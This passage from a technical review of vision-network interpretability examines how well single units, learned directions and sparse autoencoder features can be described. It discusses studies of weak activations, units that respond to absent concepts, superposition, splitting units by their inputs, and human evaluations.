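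Even the better descriptions leave out most of what matters to the output. When simulated activations replaced the real ones in the ResNet-50, linear explanations scored 0.073, compared with 0.022 for the best earlier method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that both the simulator and the descriptions could improve, but they suspect that the units themselves cause much of the difficulty, because many may have no simple description.

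A sum also can't express interactions. If the skiing unit has an activation of 9 on a skier with a dog, the formula wrongly predicts 12.

### A description for each part of the range

Another approach is to divide a unit's range of activations and describe each part separately. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sort a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters of similar values. For each cluster, they mark the positions whose activations fall within it and find the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with those positions.

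In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the lowest activations mostly led to formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues then ran the method on untrained networks, where activations mean nothing, and found similar formulas at every activation level. They conclude that the method produces these formulas when there is nothing specific to find, and they call activation ranges with such formulas unspecialised. The table shows how often these ranges occurred among 128 randomly chosen units in each of two networks.

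| Cluster | Unspecialised in ResNet-18, with ReLU (%) | Unspecialised in DenseNet-161, without ReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93 | 5 |
| 2 | 37 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 95 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 (highest) | 0 | 5 |

The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and zero falls near the middle of the range. The middle cluster in this layer is the unspecialised one, which suggests that activations near zero lack a clear meaning. The most negative activations nearly always have a specific label.

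The unspecialised formulas also show why a high IoU can be misleading. In the ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 for the lowest cluster and 0.09 for the highest. A formula such as "black OR blue OR grey" covers a large part of most pictures, so it overlaps well with any large, scattered set of positions.

Above the unspecialised range, La Rosa and colleagues often found what they call progressive specialisation, in which lower activations match general things such as buildings or sky and higher ones match more specific objects. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. The weaker activations often surrounded the object that produced the strongest ones. The strongest responses of such a unit are a fair guide to the others.

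Other units match unrelated concepts at different activation levels. One unit's levels matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. Mu and Andreas judged 31 per cent of units polysemantic from their strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues considered the whole range of activations and put the figure at about 85 per cent. They caution that the judgement is subjective, and a unit with five formulas has more chances to include an unrelated concept.

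### Masking one range at a time

A range of activations can have a description without affecting the network's decisions, so La Rosa and colleagues also masked each cluster and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking the five clusters, from lowest to highest, changed 9.7, 12.9, 12.3, 11.6 and 13.8 per cent of predictions. The researchers conclude that the full range of activations affects decisions.

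That is probably true, but the test can't show whether weak and strong activations matter equally. The clusters contain different numbers of positions, and the researchers ran no control that masked the same number of positions at random. Masking only the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of predictions, about as many as masking a whole cluster, which suggests that each strong activation matters more.

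The lowest cluster was nearly always unspecialised, but masking it still changed almost one prediction in ten. Activations can therefore affect the output even when they match no particular concept.

### Units activated by what is missing

A unit may respond weakly to a picture because the picture contains nothing that affects the unit, or because it contains something that suppresses it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation.

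Such a unit needs a negative weight from a channel that detects the concept, and something else to activate it when the concept is absent. That can be another concept or a constant built into the unit. Suppose a unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4 \times \text{collie} - 3 \times \text{Leonberger})$$

where each word stands for 1 if features of that breed are present and 0 if not. The unit has an activation of 4 on a Border Collie and 1 on a picture with features of both breeds. On a Leonberger alone the total is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A car also gives 0.

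The top images for this unit would all show Border Collies, which is correct but incomplete. A heatmap of those images can't mark a Leonberger's face, because none of them contains one. Studying the full range of activations doesn't help either if the researcher records them after the ReLU, where a Leonberger and a car give the same value. Hesse and colleagues make this criticism of linear explanations.

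They propose two changes to existing methods:

- Look for the pictures or patches that give the lowest activation, measured before the ReLU.
- Compute attribution for a class on pictures of other classes. Credit for "Border Collie" on a picture of a Leonberger should be negative where the Leonberger's features lower the score.

One test used a small network trained to tell whether a picture contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had learned to weight red and blue pixels positively and green pixels negatively. Ordinary attribution and the most activating patches showed only the red and blue pixels, while the modified versions showed the green pixel.

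In ImageNet networks, they took the 100 pictures that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier, pasted a small patch into a random corner and measured the channel's average activation.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One of the channel's most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| One of the channel's least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

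A random patch has little effect, so covering a corner doesn't explain the drop. Hesse and colleagues also tried patches of concepts that follow a NOT in Mu and Andreas's logical formulas. These suppressed the channels no more than random patches did. A NOT means only that the concept rarely overlaps with the channel's active positions, which is also true of concepts that have no effect on the channel.

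The least activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of the VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in the ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer. So nearly every channel has some patches that suppress it. This doesn't mean that nearly every channel detects the absence of something people could name, because the researchers chose the patches for their low activations, their definition doesn't require the patches to share a theme, and a statistically significant effect can be small.

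Some channels do show a clear theme. For several channels that were important for one class, the patches that suppressed the channel came from similar classes, such as Leonbergers for a Border Collie channel. The researchers illustrated each of these channels with three patches, picked by hand from the eight that activated it least. For two of the channels, they also show all eight, which include other concepts.

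To test the effect on decisions, the researchers took correctly classified pictures, found the most important channel for each and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed for 84 per cent of pictures, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But the patches can also change a prediction by adding evidence for another class, as a patch showing a Leonberger does for "Leonberger". When the researchers prevented any activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the prediction changed for 8.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. This smaller difference is the better estimate of how much suppression alone matters.

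A network can remain biased after a correction that overlooks how it uses the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured sticker beside it. They penalised the network for using the sticker as evidence for "benign". It still classified only 17 per cent of malignant lesions correctly when a sticker was present, because it had learned to use a missing sticker as evidence for "malignant". A penalty that covered both kinds of evidence raised this to 43 per cent.

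### Are weak activations noise?

Ji and colleagues, who developed SIEVE, object that descriptions of low activations may be ambiguous. They mention this only in passing and don't test it, but other results give it some support. The lowest activations in the ResNet-18 led to the same formulas as random ones. According to Oikarinen and Weng, a 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that units quickly become harder for people to understand beyond their strongest activations.

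Ji and colleagues also describe a ResNet-50 unit whose strongest response was a good guide to its role. The unit responded mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it lowered accuracy mostly on cats and related animals.

Most of the evidence on the other side shows that weak activations change predictions, but a random disturbance would change some predictions too. Weak activations could be noise, or they could have a meaning that is hard to put into words. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to test whether the network uses the differences between weak activations, and whether those differences depend on what is in the picture.

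For the first test, the researchers could replace all of a unit's activations in a low range with their average. If the invented skiing unit varies between 2 and 4 on dogs, they would set it to 3 on all of them. If the predictions stay the same, the network does not use the variation. If the predictions change, the researchers would still need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size to the same number of activations.

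Researchers could fit a description to the weak activations alone and test how well it predicts weak activations on new pictures. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show what score to expect by chance. To include negative activations, they would have to record the values before the ReLU.

Editing pictures would give the most direct evidence. For the channel that responds to skiing and dogs, a researcher could take pictures of dogs in snow and remove either the dog or the snow. If removing the dog eliminates the activation, the weak response is to dogs, which the top images did not show. If removing the snow eliminates it, the top images were representative of what the channel responds to.

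## Is a single unit the right thing to select?

A channel that responds to skiing and, more weakly, to dogs has no short description, and a single channel may be the wrong thing to describe. Later layers use all of a layer's channels together, so a network can work well even if no single channel stands for something people would recognise. Some researchers therefore look for more interpretable combinations of channels and study those instead.

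### One axis of a larger space

At each position of a picture, a layer with $p$ channels produces $p$ activations. This list is a vector, a point in a space with $p$ axes, and each unit is one axis. A direction in the space is a list of weights $v$, and the layer's activation along it is the weighted sum

$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle = \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations for picture $x$. A weight of 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others gives that unit alone. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the word "feature" for a direction that people can interpret, and points out that single units may not be among them.

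An example with two invented units shows how this can happen.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Wheel | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Dog's ear | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Wheel and dog's ear | 11 | 5 | 16 | 6 |

Unit A has the same activation for a wheel as for an ear. Unit B's activation rises for wheels and falls for ears, so it is 5 when the picture has both or neither. But the sum of the two activations is 16 when there is a wheel and 10 otherwise, and A minus B is 6 when there is an ear and 0 otherwise.

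Importance scores have the same problem. Suppose a class score is A − B, so it depends only on ears. On the picture of a wheel, gradient times activation gives A a score of 8 and B a score of −8. Both look important, although they cancel and the class score is 0. If we score the two combinations instead, both get 0 on the wheel, and the difference gets the full class score of 6 on the ear.

### Random directions and rotated axes

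Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units are special. For a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, they collected the held-out images that most activated individual units, then did the same for random directions in activation space. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For example, one unit responded to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in the individual units.

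Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no count or score. A few top images may also look alike simply because they show the same digit. Several of their rows of digits, for units and random directions alike, consist mostly of one digit. Pictures of the same digit probably have similar activations in a late layer, so if one 2 has a high activation along a direction, other 2s will tend to as well.

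Bau and colleagues tested the claim in *Network Dissection*. If most directions are interpretable, rotating the axes should change which concepts they match but not how many. When the researchers rotated AlexNet's channels by mixing them randomly, the number of distinct concepts fell by 80 per cent. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they rotated.

The rotation loses no information. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output, $Q$ the rotation and $g$ the rest of the network, the later layers can undo the rotation before they do anything else:

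$$g\big(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\big) = g\big(f(x)\big)$$

The rotated network therefore classifies every picture exactly as before. A layer can be just as useful for classification even when its axes match far fewer concepts.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a direction's top few images look alike. Bau and colleagues asked whether the regions where a direction is most active match a concept on their list, and they counted each concept once. A random direction can have similar-looking top images without matching any listed concept, and several directions can match the same concept. The rotation experiment is the stronger evidence because it counts the distinct concepts that units match and compares that total with the total for randomly rotated axes. It also agrees with the ablation tests of Zhou and colleagues, in which removing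 a single unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture of units did. But the rotation experiment shows only that units are better than random axes. A method that searches for good directions might do better than either.

### More features than units

The wheel and ear example has two features and two units, but a real layer may need to represent many more features than it has units. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks manage this by giving features directions that partly overlap. Three features can share two units, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

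$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is present, the two units have activations of 1 and 0. The sums along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so only the first feature registers. When the first two features are present, the sums are ½, ½ and −1, so those two features register at half strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and nothing registers.

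Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a beak and a car mirror. They mention a second possible cause of polysemantic units, which is that the network's features may not line up with its units, as in the wheel and ear example.

Channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 is polysemantic, as it is important for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". A researcher who selected it because it supported "cauliflower" in one picture would find clocks among its exemplars, and the importance score would not show which of the two patterns had mattered in that picture.

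Averaging scores over many pictures can also hide a channel's importance to one class. Suppose one channel adds 2 to the correct class's score on both clocks and cauliflowers, while another adds 3 on clocks and nothing on cauliflowers. Averaged over both classes, the first channel scores 2 and the second 1.5, although the second matters more to clocks. Wang and colleagues, who developed HONES, warn that neurons involved in several routes through a network can receive inflated scores.

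### Splitting a unit by its inputs

The patterns of a clock and a cauliflower probably reach channel 1660 through different channels in the previous layer. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses such differences to separate a unit's responses. It takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and uses gradient times activation to compute how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to that activation. It then sorts the images into groups, usually two, with similar contributions. Each group defines a "virtual" unit. In a ResNet-50, the method split one unit into a virtual unit for lipsticks and another for boars.

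This helps explain a single decision. After selecting a unit, the researcher can compute the contributions to it on the picture in question and see which group they resemble more. If they resemble the cauliflower group, the clocks among the exemplars are irrelevant to this decision.

Dreyer and colleagues compared this method with an older one that groups images by the activations of the unit's own layer. Grouping by contributions gave more coherent groups, as measured by CLIP's similarity between the cropped images, but the test did not involve people. The layer's activations also reflect content unrelated to the unit. For a unit that responded to vegetation on the horizon, they varied with whether the picture contained aeroplanes or boats. However, with the number of groups fixed at two, grouping by contributions splits even units that respond to only one thing. Because it uses only the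 top 100 images, it might also divide the skiing-and-dog unit into two kinds of skiing.

Hesse and colleagues go further and build the split into the network. They sort a channel's incoming connections into three sets: those that matter mainly for clocks, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. One copy of the channel keeps the clock connections and the rest, and another keeps the cauliflower connections and the rest. Adding the two copies would count the shared connections twice, so they subtract a third copy that keeps only those connections, which gives exactly the original activation.

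They tested this on all the channels in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On new pictures from the two classes, the copy meant for the class averaged 114 or 125 per cent of the original activation, and the other copy averaged −9 or −21 per cent. The split works well for pairs of classes, but it requires class labels and can miss concepts that do not match the labels.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It groups a unit's strongest activations by the contributions behind them, choosing the number of groups from the data, and divides the unit's weights among subunits, one per group. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 for fur, 3 for strings and 1 for edges. A dog subunit might receive weights of 2, 0 and ½, and a violin subunit 0, 3 and ½. On a picture with fur at 2, strings at 0 and edges at 2, the original unit gives 6, the dog subunit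 5 and the violin subunit 1. The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, so their activations add up to the original activation and the network's output stays the same.

### Replacing units with learned features

A sparse autoencoder discards the units and learns a new set of features for the whole layer. It is a small second network with two parts. The encoder turns the layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

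$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The second penalises large feature activations and pushes most of them to zero, so only a few features represent each input. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's space, given by its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. If units are hard to interpret because of superposition, the longer list makes it possible to represent each feature separately.

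*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. One of the network's units responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. A larger penalty $\lambda$ weakened the mixed feature and strengthened the other two. The features therefore depend on the settings as well as the network.

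*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with the original units of CLIP. Its score averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. When asked which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, people chose the higher-scoring set for 79 per cent of 1,000 questions.

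The highest score for any original unit was 0.01. For one type of autoencoder with no more features than the layer has units, the highest scores were between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. With 64 times as many features, they reached 1.00. These scores describe only the best units and features. The scoring method puts the original units at a disadvantage because it rescales each unit's range to run from 0 to 1. If a unit varies between −10 and 10, a picture with an activation of zero gets a weight of 0.5, so nearly every picture counts towards the average. Most features are at zero on most pictures, so only the few pictures that activate them count.

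Bağcı and colleagues made a broader comparison on DINOv2, a vision transformer. In the table, coherence measures how alike the top images are. Simulation measures how well a single concept predicts activations, including weak activations, over the whole probing dataset. Accuracy is the percentage of images classified correctly when the reconstructed activations replace the originals. The last column gives the percentage of variation in the activations that the reconstruction keeps.

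| Components | Coherence | Simulation | Accuracy | Variation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 | 99.97 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching-pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

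Whether autoencoder features are clearer than units depends on the autoencoder. The basic and JumpReLU versions had less coherent top images than the original units, and a panel of three AI models also ranked them below the units. The archetypal and matching-pursuit versions were much clearer than the units but reduced accuracy. DUNE did well on both clarity and accuracy, in a comparison run by its own developers. Its subunits have drawbacks that the table does not show. They are active on most inputs, can be negative, and may duplicate subunits of other units.

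### Do people find learned directions clearer?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested learned directions on people. They began with 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations $A$ as

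$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

with no negative entries in $Z$ or $D$. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how much of each direction is present in each image. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images, and compared it with the unit.

Participants did a version of Borowski and colleagues' task, choosing between two new images after seeing nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. The three experiments had 481 participants in total, and each person saw images for either units or directions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, which would be 50% by guessing. The margins of error are about 1.5 points.

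| Experiment | Learned directions | Units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50, weak images from similar classes | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| VGG-16, weak images from similar classes | 81.5 | 77.1 |

The second experiment deals with a flaw in the first. If all the strong images show dogs and all the weak ones show monkeys, a participant can answer correctly by recognising the animals, without noticing what pattern activates the unit. The researchers therefore chose weak images with the same or related class labels, though they say this only partly solved the problem. With this control, the advantage of learned directions in ResNet-50 grew from about 5 points to 9.

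Colin and colleagues also used a gradient-based score to measure how much the directions mattered to each network's decisions. The directions were about as important as the units in ResNet-50 and slightly more important in VGG-16. They became easier to interpret in deeper layers, but the units showed no significant trend.

The choice between units and directions also affected which network seemed easier to understand. The two networks had similar scores with units, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 points higher with directions. Its directions were spread over more units, which the researchers take as a sign of greater superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's finding that newer networks are no easier to understand than GoogLeNet may therefore not hold for learned directions.

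This is the best evidence so far that people find learned directions clearer, but it covers a favourable selection of them. The researchers kept only one direction in ten, the one that dominated the unit's strongest images. Such a direction is likely to have exemplars that look alike, and the other nine may be harder to interpret. The study also didn't test sparse autoencoders. Participants were right more than three-quarters of the time with ordinary units, so the advantage of learned directions is moderate.

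### How interpretable are sparse autoencoders for vision?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues examined 27 sparse autoencoders, covering three designs, three vision networks and three datasets. They scored the features by explanation and simulation. One program divided each picture into a four-by-four grid and captioned each patch. A language model then read the captions and activations for five strongly activating pictures and proposed a concept. It then used the concept to predict the feature's activations on ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The score is again a correlation.

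All 27 autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, keeping 89 to 99 per cent of the variation, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The autoencoder that reconstructs activations best is therefore not necessarily the easiest to interpret. Most of the standard quality measures were only weakly or moderately correlated with one another, and none was strongly correlated with the new score.

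The features may not be the only reason for the low scores. Captions leave out visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the captioner or the language model would also lower the score. Their check against human judgement gave a correlation of 0.62, but it used only 14 pictures and two features, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. About half of the basic autoencoders' features were also active at once, so these autoencoders were barely sparse. The main results include no scores for the networks' own units, so they don't show whether the features are an improvement on those units.

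The 2026 study also found very low values for the similarity score from the CLIP study, at most 0.11, and attributes them partly to training on patches instead of whole images. The formula may be another reason. As printed in the CLIP study, it divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight. If only ten of 1,000 images activate a feature, and those ten are identical and activate it fully, the printed formula gives about 0.0001, while dividing by the total weight gives 1. The CLIP study reports scores of 1.00, so it presumably divided by the total weight. In the 2026 study, the sparsest design scored lowest on every network and dataset, which is what the printed formula would produce.

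### The case for keeping units

A unit is part of the network itself, so researchers can measure and ablate it without training anything else. Wang and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their method over sparse autoencoders. Channel 1660 of a given network is also the same for everyone who studies it, whereas the features an autoencoder learns can change when training starts from different random values. When Bağcı and colleagues trained autoencoders three times on the same data, the features of the most stable design had an average similarity of 87 per cent between runs.

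A layer's units also account for its whole contribution to a class score, while an autoencoder's features may not. For example, if the layer contributes 10, the features' contributions might add up to only 8.5. The other 1.5 comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. On DINOv2, the two autoencoders with the clearest features reduced accuracy by 1.4 and 3 points. A decision that depends on the missing part could be impossible to explain with those features.

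Splitting a selected unit by its inputs keeps most of these advantages, because the parts still belong to a known unit and, in DUNE's case, add up to it exactly. It doesn't help when a feature is spread over many units that each contribute only a little. An autoencoder might represent such a feature directly, while a ranking of single units might miss all of those units.

### Learned features also need selection and many images

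Replacing units with features makes selection more necessary, because it usually increases the number of candidates. A layer of DINOv2 has 768 units, and an autoencoder eight times as wide has 6,144 features. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that studying every unit in even one layer takes an impractical amount of human attention.

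The importance scores for units also work for features. Bağcı and colleagues used attribution patching to find the subunits behind a vision-language model's answers to questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They scored each subunit by its effect on the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", then suppressed the highest-scoring ones. The model's captions then tended to leave out the target object but still mention the others. At the same rate of removal, suppressing subunits preserved more of the other objects than suppressing original units or autoencoder features.

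Such a test is needed even when the exemplars are clear. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a feature's top images can look coherent even if the feature does not influence what the model does.

One picture is also no more informative about a feature than about a unit, and even a panel of top images may not be enough to determine what the feature represents. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that top images may fail to explain features that aren't tied to a particular place in the picture.

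*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes a way to explain features without exemplars. The method gives a vision-language model a blank white image, artificially activates one feature, and has the model describe what it sees. The description shows how the feature affects the model's answer, but researchers still need a varied set of pictures to find out what activates the feature.
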